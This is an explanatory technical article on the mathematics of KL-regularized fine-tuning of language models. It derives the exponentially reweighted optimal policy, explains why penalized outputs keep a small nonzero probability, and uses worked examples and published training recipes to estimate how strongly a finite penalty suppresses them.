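# Why KL-regularized fine-tuning leaves nonzero probability on penalized outputs

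## What does KL-regularized fine-tuning optimize?

KL-regularized fine-tuning is a standard way to adjust a language model after its initial training. Developers score the model's outputs with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the model to raise its average reward minus a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The method has since become routine in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgements of their outputs. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include a KL penalty.

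Developers can use KL-regularized fine-tuning to discourage outputs that a model should never give, such as abuse or dangerous instructions. The reward function gives these outputs a low score, and training makes them rarer. However, the objective itself keeps them possible, even if training succeeds perfectly.

### The model, the reference and the reward

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A sampler draws a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the step until the response ends. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities along the way:

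$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before that token. So for each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy, and $\pi$ denotes the policy being trained.

Single responses have tiny probabilities. If every token in a hundred-token answer had probability 0.9, the whole answer would have a probability of about 0.00003. It usually makes more sense to consider the total probability of a set of responses, such as all replies that contain an insult.

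The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen model against which the training algorithm measures the policy's drift. In the usual arrangement, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers, then use the result as both the policy's starting point and the reference. The two are therefore identical at the first step of training, and the drift is zero. Lambert mentions that an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement learning run can also serve as the reference.

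The reward $r(x,y)$ may come from a reward model, a second network that predicts human judgements. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked labelers which of two summaries of the same Reddit post was better. They then trained a network to score each summary so that the difference between two scores predicts the odds of the labeler's choice. As Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. A penalty is therefore best described as a gap $c$, the amount by which the reward of a prohibited output falls below the reward of the acceptable alternatives.

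The other source is an automatic check. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) extract the final answer from the model's solution to a mathematics problem and give a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. This kind of check needs no human judgement during training, but it tests only what its programmers specified.

### The objective

For a single prompt, the training algorithm tries to find the policy that maximizes

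$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

and over a whole dataset it maximizes the average of this quantity across prompts. The first term is the expected reward: the reward of each response, weighted by how often the policy gives it. The second term is the charge for drift. It multiplies the KL divergence by a positive number $\beta$, which the developers choose.

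The KL divergence is itself an average. For each response, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference, then weight by the policy's probability and add up. For a fixed prompt, which the notation can leave out, this is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. One nat corresponds to a factor of $e$, about 2.72, in the probability ratio.

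A case with two outcomes can be done by hand. Suppose the only possible responses are "yes" and "no", and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training the policy says "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0.9\,\log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\,\log\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats.}$$

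The second piece is negative because "no" has become rarer, but the total KL divergence is never negative. Swapping the two distributions changes the value to 0.511 nats, so KL divergence is not an ordinary distance, although engineers often call it one. The version with the policy first is called reverse KL.

If the policy drops "no" and always answers "yes", the "no" term is zero, because $p \log p$ goes to zero as $p$ does, and the KL divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.693 nats. The KL penalty is therefore finite when the policy removes an output that the reference model gives, but it is infinite when the policy gives any probability to an output whose reference probability is exactly zero.

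The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward the objective subtracts for each nat of divergence. Suppose "yes" earns a reward of 1, "no" earns 0 and $\beta$ is 0.1. Raising the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.9 then adds 0.4 to the expected reward and 0.037 to the penalty, which improves the objective. At $\beta = 2$, the same change would add 0.736 to the penalty and make the objective worse.

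The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling both the rewards and $\beta$ doubles the objective and leaves the best policy unchanged. Notation also varies between papers. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, divide the reward by a constant and leave the KL term unscaled, which gives an equivalent objective. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, multiply the KL term by $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ in their formula means a weak penalty. With $\beta$ as defined here, *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilizing this kind of training, gives the standard range as 0.1 or below.

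Real training runs only approximate the formula. The KL sum covers every possible response, which is too many to compute, so the software samples responses from the policy and averages estimates of the log ratio. Shah and colleagues examined two common estimators, each placed either in the reward or in the training loss. Both estimate the divergence correctly on average, but only one of the four combinations also moves the model's parameters in the right direction on average. In another, the KL term's contribution to the parameter update averages to zero. A given piece of software may therefore be optimizing something slightly different from the intended objective above.

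### Why include the KL term at all?

The main reason for the KL term is that rewards contain errors. A reward model learns from a limited collection of outputs, and its scores become less reliable the further a new output is from that collection. Stiennon and colleagues used the KL term partly to keep the policy near the outputs their reward model had seen. Although they took care over the labels, their labelers agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time. In one experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, the reward was a classifier's estimate that a text was a positive review. They explain that maximizing this score without any constraint would lead to incoherent text. Lambert lists symptoms of runs that went wrong, including repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that reaches a wildly wrong answer.

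A KL penalty would be useful even if the reward were perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that a policy that maximizes expected reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on the few that tie for first. Such a model would answer a request for a poem with the same poem every time. The reference model already produces fluent and varied text, and the KL penalty preserves some of that fluency and variety by keeping the policy close to it. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

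The amount of variety the KL term preserves in practice is less certain. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) supports the usual view with a theoretical analysis in which diversity keeps declining without the term, while including it preserves diversity but reduces training accuracy somewhat. *ARMOR*, however, finds that at the small values of $\beta$ in common use, a policy can collapse onto a few shortcuts without a high KL penalty, provided the reference model already contained those shortcuts. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* traces the problem to the objective itself, because with a small $\beta$ and equal rewards for all correct answers, the best policy tends to be concentrated. These findings are consistent with prohibited outputs keeping some probability, since a heavily concentrated distribution can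 still leave a little probability almost everywhere.

### Very unlikely and impossible

That last point depends on the distinction between very low probability and zero probability. The support of a probability distribution is the set of outputs with probability above zero, so an output with probability $10^{-30}$ still belongs to it. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's solutions, defines collapse as concentration of probability and explicitly distinguishes this from literal removal of support.

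Sampling a model cannot always distinguish an output with a very small probability from one with probability zero. If an output has probability $s$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent samples is $1-(1-s)^n$. An output with a probability of one in a million has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a thousand samples, so a tester would almost certainly report that it never happens, even though it would almost certainly appear in ten million samples. Wu and colleagues similarly note, about correct answers to hard problems, that an ordinary model gives positive probability to every finite response that its generation rules permit, but many of those responses are too improbable to appear in any realistic test.

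Training has the same limit, because the algorithm also relies on samples. Clay and colleagues trained several models to produce one exact line from a film, rewarding only the complete line. A model that initially produced the line about 3.5% of the time learned to produce it after a plateau of 40 training steps. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned, even though the line was within its support, because the training run sampled it too rarely. With a reward that gave credit for partial matches, models could learn even lines with a negligible starting probability.

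### A running example

The calculations that follow use an example with a single prompt. The reference model answers it with a prohibited output 1% of the time, counting all prohibited responses together. Each prohibited output has reward −1, so the penalty $c$ is 1. The other 99% of answers are acceptable and have reward 0. The KL coefficient is $\beta = 0.1$ per nat, at the top of the range that *ARMOR* calls standard.

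Before training, the policy equals the reference model. Its expected reward is $0.01 \times (-1) + 0.99 \times 0 = -0.01$ and its KL divergence is zero, so the objective is −0.01. Training can raise the expected reward only by moving probability from the prohibited outputs to the acceptable ones.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, for any objective of this form with finite rewards, the best policy gives every option some probability if the reference model does. The paper presents this as an advantage because it keeps a model from collapsing onto a few outputs, but it is a problem for a developer who wants an output never to appear. The result may be surprising, since each prohibited output earns less than any alternative, and the yes-or-no case showed that removing an output entirely adds only a finite KL penalty. Why, then, does the best policy still give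 prohibited outputs some probability?

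## Why is the best policy a reweighted copy of the reference model?

The KL-regularized objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,\exp\left(r(x,y')/\beta\right)$$

We get the best policy by multiplying the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the response's reward, then dividing by the partition function $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. This is called exponential reweighting. The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so a low reward makes a response less likely without reducing its probability to zero.

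### Rewriting the objective

The proof needs only algebra and the fact that KL divergence is never negative. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version that takes four lines. Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first step is to write the reward as a logarithm, using $r(y) = \beta \log \exp(r(y)/\beta)$. Both sums then contain logarithms weighted by $\pi(y)$, and they combine into one:

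$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the reweighted reference, except that the weights in the denominator do not add up to one. They add up to $Z$. Each weight therefore equals $Z\,\pi^*(y)$, and substituting this gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is a KL divergence from a new distribution, $\pi^*$, and it can only lower the objective. The maximum is therefore $\beta \log Z$, and only $\pi^*$ reaches it.

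KL divergence is never negative because $\log u \le u - 1$ for any positive number $u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Setting $u = \pi^*(y)/\pi(y)$ and averaging over the policy's outputs gives $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) \le 0$, with equality only when the two distributions match.

We can check the identity on the yes-or-no example with $\beta = 2$. The weights are $0.5 \times e^{0.5} \approx 0.824$ for "yes" and $0.5$ for "no", so $Z \approx 1.324$ and the best policy outputs "yes" about 62% of the time. Its objective is $2 \log 1.324 \approx 0.562$. The policy that outputs "yes" 90% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.199 nats from this optimum, so by the identity its objective is $0.562 - 2 \times 0.199 \approx 0.164$. Computing the reward and the penalty directly also gives $0.9 - 0.736 = 0.164$.

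### The conditions

The formula holds under three conditions. The first is that $\beta$ is above zero. At $\beta = 0$ the reference model drops out of the objective, and every distribution over the top-scoring responses is equally good. Dymetman calls this a degeneracy, in which a policy that always gives one correct answer scores the same as one that spreads its probability over all the correct answers.

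Second, $Z$ must be finite. It always is when the number of possible responses is finite, as it is when the vocabulary is finite and responses have a maximum length. With infinitely many responses, $Z$ is still finite if the rewards have an upper limit. Without such a limit, there may be no best policy. Suppose the reference model gives exactly one response of each length $n$, with probability $2^{-n}$, and the reward is $n$ with $\beta = 1$. A policy that always gives the response of length $n$ then has an objective of $n - n\log 2 \approx 0.31n$, which grows without limit as $n$ increases.

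The last condition is that the policy can be any probability distribution, chosen separately for each prompt. A neural network does not meet this condition, because the same parameters produce its answers to every prompt. Korbak and colleagues note that a parametric language model may be unable to represent the optimum. The identity is still useful in that case. Dymetman shows that maximizing the objective over any restricted set of policies is the same as finding the policy in that set with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. So $\pi^*$ remains the target of training even if the network cannot represent it.

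Developers also can't compute $\pi^*$ directly and skip the training, because $Z$ is a sum over all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues point out that even estimating $Z$ takes a lot of computation.

### Which outputs survive

For two responses to the same prompt, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

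The best policy is a copy of the reference model in the sense that any two responses with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities. In the running example, all acceptable answers have reward 0, so the best policy raises their probabilities by the same factor. The probabilities of the prohibited outputs also fall by a shared factor, so the most common prohibited output in the reference model remains the most common.

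With finite rewards, the optimal policy and its reference also have the same support. If the reference probability of $y$ is above zero, so is $\pi^*(y)$, because the formula multiplies the reference probability by an exponential and $1/Z$, which are both positive. This direction is the full-support theorem in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*.

Conversely, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that the best policy assigns zero probability to any output that has zero probability under the reference model, however high that output's reward. Any probability on such an output would make the KL penalty infinite, whereas keeping the reference model unchanged gives a finite objective value.

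*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that, with a pass-or-fail reward, the best policy is the reference model itself if the reference always fails or always succeeds on a prompt. A model that always fails therefore goes on failing. A penalty likewise has no effect on a prompt where every response the reference model can give is prohibited and has the same low reward, because it multiplies all the weights equally and dividing by $Z$ cancels it. A penalty works only by moving probability towards better responses that the reference model already gives.

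### Why zero is never optimal

The algebra proves that the best policy keeps some probability on prohibited outputs, but the reason is still not very intuitive, because dropping an output entirely adds only a finite amount to the KL penalty. A second derivation, which uses calculus, makes the reason clearer.

The probabilities must add up to one, so raising one means lowering others. The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda$ that stands for the value of a unit of probability at the optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds the term $\lambda\left(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\right)$ to the objective, differentiates with respect to $\pi(y)$, and sets the result to zero:

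$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the reference probability times $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ times a constant, which must be $1/Z$. The objective is strictly concave (it curves downwards everywhere), so this solution is the only maximum.

This derivation does not cover the case $\pi(y) = 0$. Because a probability cannot go below zero, the derivative need not be zero at a maximum where $\pi(y) = 0$. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing a model's outputs during generation, writes out the constraint $\pi(y) \ge 0$ and applies the derivative condition only where $\pi(y) > 0$. To complete the argument, we still have to check that zero is never the best choice.

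The check uses the marginal value of probability on an output, meaning the rate at which the objective changes as that probability rises:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi(y)} = r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right)$$

As $\pi(y)$ approaches zero, the logarithm goes to minus infinity and the whole expression goes to plus infinity. The reward contributes only a fixed amount, so no finite penalty can offset this. Outputs with nonzero probability under the policy have a finite marginal value. If $\pi(y)$ is zero, moving a small enough amount of probability from one of these outputs to $y$ therefore improves the objective.

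The total KL penalty for removing an output is finite even though the marginal value of its probability is infinite at $p = 0$, because the curve $p \log p$ reaches zero there but is vertical. Removing the last small amount of probability adds very little to the KL penalty in total, but a great deal per unit of probability removed. The penalty $c$ on the output also acts per unit of probability, but at a constant rate.

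In the running example, the untrained policy has an objective of −0.01. Removing the prohibited outputs and redistributing their probability proportionally among the others raises the expected reward to 0 and adds a KL penalty of $0.1 \times \log(1/0.99)$, so the objective rises to about −0.001. Restoring the prohibited outputs to a total probability of one in ten million lowers the expected reward by $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$, but it lowers the KL penalty by about $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$, so the objective is slightly higher than when their probability was zero.

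The slight improvement is nearly all there is to gain. The exact optimum scores less than one ten-millionth of a unit of reward above the policy that gives the output zero probability, a difference that a training run based on samples would be very unlikely to detect. The KL term therefore opposes removal only weakly. The marginal value of adding probability to an output grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. At $\beta = 0.1$, each tenfold reduction in the output's probability raises that value by just 0.23. A larger penalty greatly lowers the probability at which this value balances the penalty, but such a probability always exists.

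Only half of the KL term causes this effect. The negative of the KL divergence splits into two parts:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out the policy is. The second part is a bonus for outputs that are likely under the reference model. The infinite slope comes from the entropy, because the bonus has a constant marginal value and would not by itself stop a policy from giving an output zero probability.

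In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) fine-tuned melody-writing networks using rules of music theory as the reward. Their simplest method added the pretrained network's log probabilities to the reward but left out the entropy. Its optimal policy was deterministic and always chose the single best next note, so they had to reintroduce randomness when generating melodies. With the full KL term, which includes the entropy, the optimal policy was stochastic.

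### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of new evidence and rescales the result. The reference model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior.

If all rewards are zero or negative, $\exp(r/\beta)$ lies between 0 and 1, so we can use it as an acceptance probability. We draw a response from the reference model, accept it with probability $\exp(r/\beta)$, and draw again if it is rejected. The accepted responses follow $\pi^*$ exactly, and $Z$ is the share of draws that are accepted. In the running example, acceptable answers are always accepted, and a prohibited answer is accepted about once in every 22,000 times it is drawn. A finite penalty can make this probability very small but never zero, which in Bayesian terms means that evidence of finite strength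 cannot reduce a positive prior to zero.

Under this interpretation, fine-tuning is a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching for the closest distribution within a manageable set. Korbak and colleagues argue that this separates the choice of target distribution from the question of how well training approximates it. The leftover probability on prohibited outputs is part of the target, so a better training algorithm would reproduce it more accurately.

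The interpretation describes the end point of training and explains less about how the policy gets there. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it does not yet explain why expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout RLHF, as Bai and colleagues reported in 2022.

In online discussion of the paper, critics made the more basic objection that a decision-maker should choose the output that looks best given its beliefs, not sample from a posterior. They argued that someone who wants ten varied answers could include variety in the reward, since staying close to web text is a rather indirect way to get it. On this view, the KL term is a practical way to keep the policy where the reward model is still accurate.

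Others defended the posterior, arguing that if the reward model will always be imperfect, the human knowledge in the reference model can make up for some of the reward model's errors. One participant doubted that people would ever be able to give reliable feedback on hard questions, and therefore thought it was important to stay close to existing data. Korbak replied that the answer depends on whether the developers want an agent that acts in the world or a model of a distribution over texts.

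Critics and defenders can both accept the mathematics but disagree about whether $\pi^*$ is the right policy to aim for. The critics have a strong case on prohibited outputs. Variety among acceptable answers is useful, but that is no reason to keep a small chance of dangerous instructions. The defenders' best argument is that rewards contain errors, which applies less clearly when the developers are certain that an output is unacceptable.

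### Where the formula comes from

The formula is much older than language models. In statistical physics it is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, which gives the probability that a system in contact with its surroundings is in a particular state. States with higher energy are exponentially less likely, and the temperature sets how quickly the probability falls. In fine-tuning, negative reward corresponds to energy and $\beta$ to temperature. At any temperature above zero, a state of finite energy keeps some probability, just as a penalized output does after fine-tuning.

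*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the later history. Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007 independently reached related results in control theory, the study of how to steer a system over time. Todorov considered problems in which the controller receives a KL penalty for changing the system's natural behavior, and found that the optimal policy has the exponential form. Ziebart derived the same form in 2010 for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied. This is the special case in which the reference gives every action equal probability, because the KL penalty then equals negative entropy plus a constant.

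In 2017, *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* treated several of these methods as versions of one problem, for agents that take many actions in sequence. The same restriction on support applies there, so the optimum gives zero probability to any state-action pair that has zero probability under the reference.

Sequence Tutor applied the idea to pretrained sequence models, using the pretrained network as the reference, and Ziegler and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 three years later. According to Dymetman, language model researchers largely rediscovered the earlier results independently.

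The reference can change during training instead of staying fixed at the original model. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) calls the solution "classical" and uses it to train agents on data from slightly outdated checkpoints, with the checkpoint that generated the data as the reference for each update. Prohibited outputs still keep a nonzero probability, because each exact update multiplies that probability by a positive number, and no finite series of such multiplications reaches zero.

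The best-known use of the formula in language-model training is direct preference optimization (Rafailov et al.), which rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy and the reference model. This lets developers train on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

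## How rare does a finite penalty make a prohibited output?

In the running example, the best policy gives a prohibited output about once in 2.2 million answers, compared with once in a hundred for the reference model. The best policy's rate depends only on the reference model's rate and the ratio of the penalty $c$ to $\beta$.

### The odds formula

Let $p$ be the reference model's total probability of a prohibited output on some prompt, and $p^*$ the best policy's. Suppose that every prohibited output earns $c$ less than every acceptable one. Adding up the reweighted probabilities of each group and dividing one total by the other cancels $Z$:

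$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{-c/\beta}$$

Each side equals the odds of a prohibited output, its probability divided by the probability of all other outputs. The penalty multiplies these odds by $e^{-c/\beta}$, the suppression factor. A penalty of 1 at $\beta = 0.1$ has the same effect as a penalty of 10 at $\beta = 1$.

In the running example, the reference odds are $0.01/0.99 \approx 0.0101$ and the suppression factor is $e^{-10} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-5}$. Multiplying them gives new odds of about $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$. The probability is practically the same because the odds are so small.

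On a hostile prompt, the reference model might give prohibited outputs 99.9% of the time, which is odds of 999 to 1. The same penalty reduces these odds to 0.045, a probability of 4.3%, so the best policy still gives a prohibited output about once in 23 answers. The suppression factor reduces the odds 22,000-fold on both prompts, but the hostile prompt started with odds almost 100,000 times higher.

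So a few bad prompts can account for most of the leftover probability. If one prompt in 10,000 were like the hostile one and the rest were like the running example, that one prompt would produce about 90% of all prohibited outputs.

### The penalty is a gap

Rewards count only relative to the alternatives, so a prohibited output's rarity depends on how much less total reward it receives than they do, counting anything it gains from other parts of the reward.

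*TherapyGym* (2026), which trains therapy chatbots, combines nine skill scores, each between 0 and 1, with a penalty for safety violations. It tried penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 and kept 0.1 because the larger ones often made the total reward negative early on and destabilized training. A negative total is harmless in the formula for the best policy, so the instability presumably came from the training procedure. With a penalty of 0.1, an unsafe response that earns 0.1 more for skill than the safe alternatives has a reward gap of zero, so the best policy gives it the same odds against them as the reference model did.

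Errors in the reward also shrink the gap. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes checkers that pass some bad outputs and fail some good ones. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, the average gap is the pass rate of good outputs minus the pass rate of bad ones. A checker that passes 75% of acceptable outputs and 25% of prohibited ones gives a gap of 0.5. In the running example, that smaller gap would raise the leftover probability about 150-fold, to $6.8 \times 10^{-5}$.

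That calculation assumes the errors are random. A checker that always misses the same prohibited outputs is worse, because those outputs have no penalty at all. *Llama 2* (2023) used a safety model to score responses to risky prompts. For other prompts, it used the safety score only if that score fell below a threshold, and otherwise used a helpfulness score. On Meta's test set, the threshold caught 55% of unsafe responses. If 45% of the prohibited probability in the running example escaped the penalty, the leftover would be about 0.45%, and no increase in $c$ would lower it much further.

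### Working backwards from a target rate

A developer may prefer to start with an acceptable rate of prohibited outputs, $\varepsilon$, and calculate the ratio that achieves it. Setting $p^* = \varepsilon$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\frac{c}{\beta} = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a target rate of one in a billion, the ratio of the penalty to $\beta$ must be about 16 on the running example's prompt and 28 on the hostile one. At $\beta = 0.1$, that means penalties of 1.6 and 2.8. Making the target ten times lower adds only 2.3 to the ratio, so in theory, very low rates need only moderate penalties.

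Dymetman derives this formula for a reward of 1 or 0 and argues that a target rate is easier to interpret than $\beta$. Suppose 90% of outputs should be valid. Then $\beta$ should be 0.23 if the reference model produces valid outputs 10% of the time, and 0.46 if it does so half the time. If the reference model already reaches 90%, $\beta$ should be infinite, which leaves the model unchanged. Using the same $\beta$ for all three models would therefore give them different rates of valid outputs.

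The drawback is that the formula requires $p$. Dymetman suggests estimating it by running the checker on a batch of the reference model's outputs. This works badly for rare outputs, since a thousand samples may contain none, but because the formula takes a logarithm, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten changes the required ratio by only 2.3. A harder problem is that $p$ varies between prompts, while developers usually choose one $\beta$ for all of them. To meet the target on every prompt, they would have to set the ratio for the prompt that requires the largest one.

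*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* does adjust $\beta$ for each prompt, using success rates estimated once before training. But it studies objectives that reward a model if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, which would be a poor way to discourage prohibited outputs. With $k = 2$, its equation leaves prohibited outputs with a probability of 0.85% in the running example, barely below the original 1%, because two attempts are rarely both prohibited.

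### Suppression factors in published recipes

Published values of $\beta$ vary widely, as do the reward scales used with them. *Llama 2* used 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for its two larger ones, after rescaling the reward to a standard spread. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also normalized its rewards and used 0.05. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave 10 points for a correct answer and used 0.05 for its 8-billion-parameter model.

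Values of $\beta$ have fallen furthest in work with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one against the others. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a decline from 0.04 to 0.001, and then to no KL term at all in several recipes. It explains that a rule-based reward leaves no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 0.001 for its reasoning model, and *Through the Valley* (2025), a study of small reasoning models, used 0.0001. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) combined a $\beta$ of 0.01 with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 for invalid actions, the same ratio as in the running example.

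The table gives the suppression factor for each recipe. Where the developers normalized the rewards, it assumes a gap of one standard deviation.

| Recipe | $\beta$ | Reward scale | Gap $c$ | Suppression factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* | 0.01 | 0.1 off for an invalid action | 0.1 | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* | 0.05 | normalized | 1 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
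| *Llama 2*, 7B and 13B | 0.01 | normalized | 1 | $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$ |
| *Llama 2*, 34B and 70B | 0.005 | normalized | 1 | $1.4 \times 10^{-87}$ |
| *Tulu 3*, 8B | 0.05 | 10 if correct, otherwise 0 | 10 | $1.4 \times 10^{-87}$ |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | normalized within each group | 1 | about $10^{-434}$ |
| *Through the Valley* | 0.0001 | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 1 | about $10^{-4343}$ |

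Most of these factors are so small that, at the optimum, nobody would ever see a penalized output, even on the hostile prompt. Trained models still produce such outputs at measurable rates, so the optimum alone cannot explain those rates.

The exact factors are unreliable because $\beta$ sits inside an exponential, so small differences in $\beta$ change them enormously. For its 70-billion-parameter model, *Tulu 3* gives $\beta$ as 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another. These values imply factors of about $10^{-62}$ and $6 \times 10^{-7}$, respectively.

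The coefficients also mean different things. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns against comparing $\beta$ directly between GRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO adds it to the training loss as a separate term.

GRPO also divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation but leaves the KL term unchanged. Rad and colleagues show that, with a perfect checker, this makes the reward gap between good and bad outputs $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the policy's current rate of bad outputs. The gap is about 10 when $q$ is 1% and about 1,000 when $q$ is one in a million, so the effective penalty grows as bad outputs become rarer. Even so, they find that $q$ settles above zero for any positive $\beta$.

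The formula applies to very large groups. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question. In a group of that size with one prohibited response, the gap is only about 4. If a group contains no prohibited response, the penalty has no effect on that update.

During the 10,400-step run for the first version of its model, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. After each replacement, the penalty acts again from a lower starting probability. If training reached the optimum before each replacement, the suppression factors would multiply, and two rounds would reduce the running example's leftover probability to $2 \times 10^{-11}$.

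Some developers use no KL term even for safety training. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), for example, sets the KL coefficient to zero while rewarding safe responses. The formula does not apply to such a model, so any unsafe outputs that remain must have another cause.

### What the leftover adds to the objective

The KL term only weakly opposes giving prohibited outputs exactly zero probability, and the odds formula gives the size of the effect for any prompt. We can compare the best policy with what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with every prohibited output removed and the relative probabilities of all other outputs unchanged.

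The filtered model's KL divergence from the reference is $-\log(1-p)$, which in the running example costs about 0.001 units of reward. The best policy's objective is $\beta \log Z$, and its advantage over the filtered model is

$$\beta\log\left(1+\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{-c/\beta}\right) \approx \beta\,\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{-c/\beta}$$

This is $\beta$ times the leftover odds, or $4.6 \times 10^{-8}$ in the running example. Training improves the objective by about 0.009, so keeping the leftover accounts for roughly one part in 200,000 of the improvement. On the hostile prompt, exact removal requires a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, which is a penalty of 0.69 units of reward, but the best policy's advantage over exact removal is only 0.0044.

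Producing prohibited outputs far too often lowers the objective more than never producing them. In the running example, a policy that produced them a hundred times as often as the optimal policy would score $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$ lower on the objective, about 360 times the loss from removing them entirely. So if a trained model produces prohibited outputs far more often than the formula predicts, the KL term is not the reason, because making them rarer would still raise the objective.

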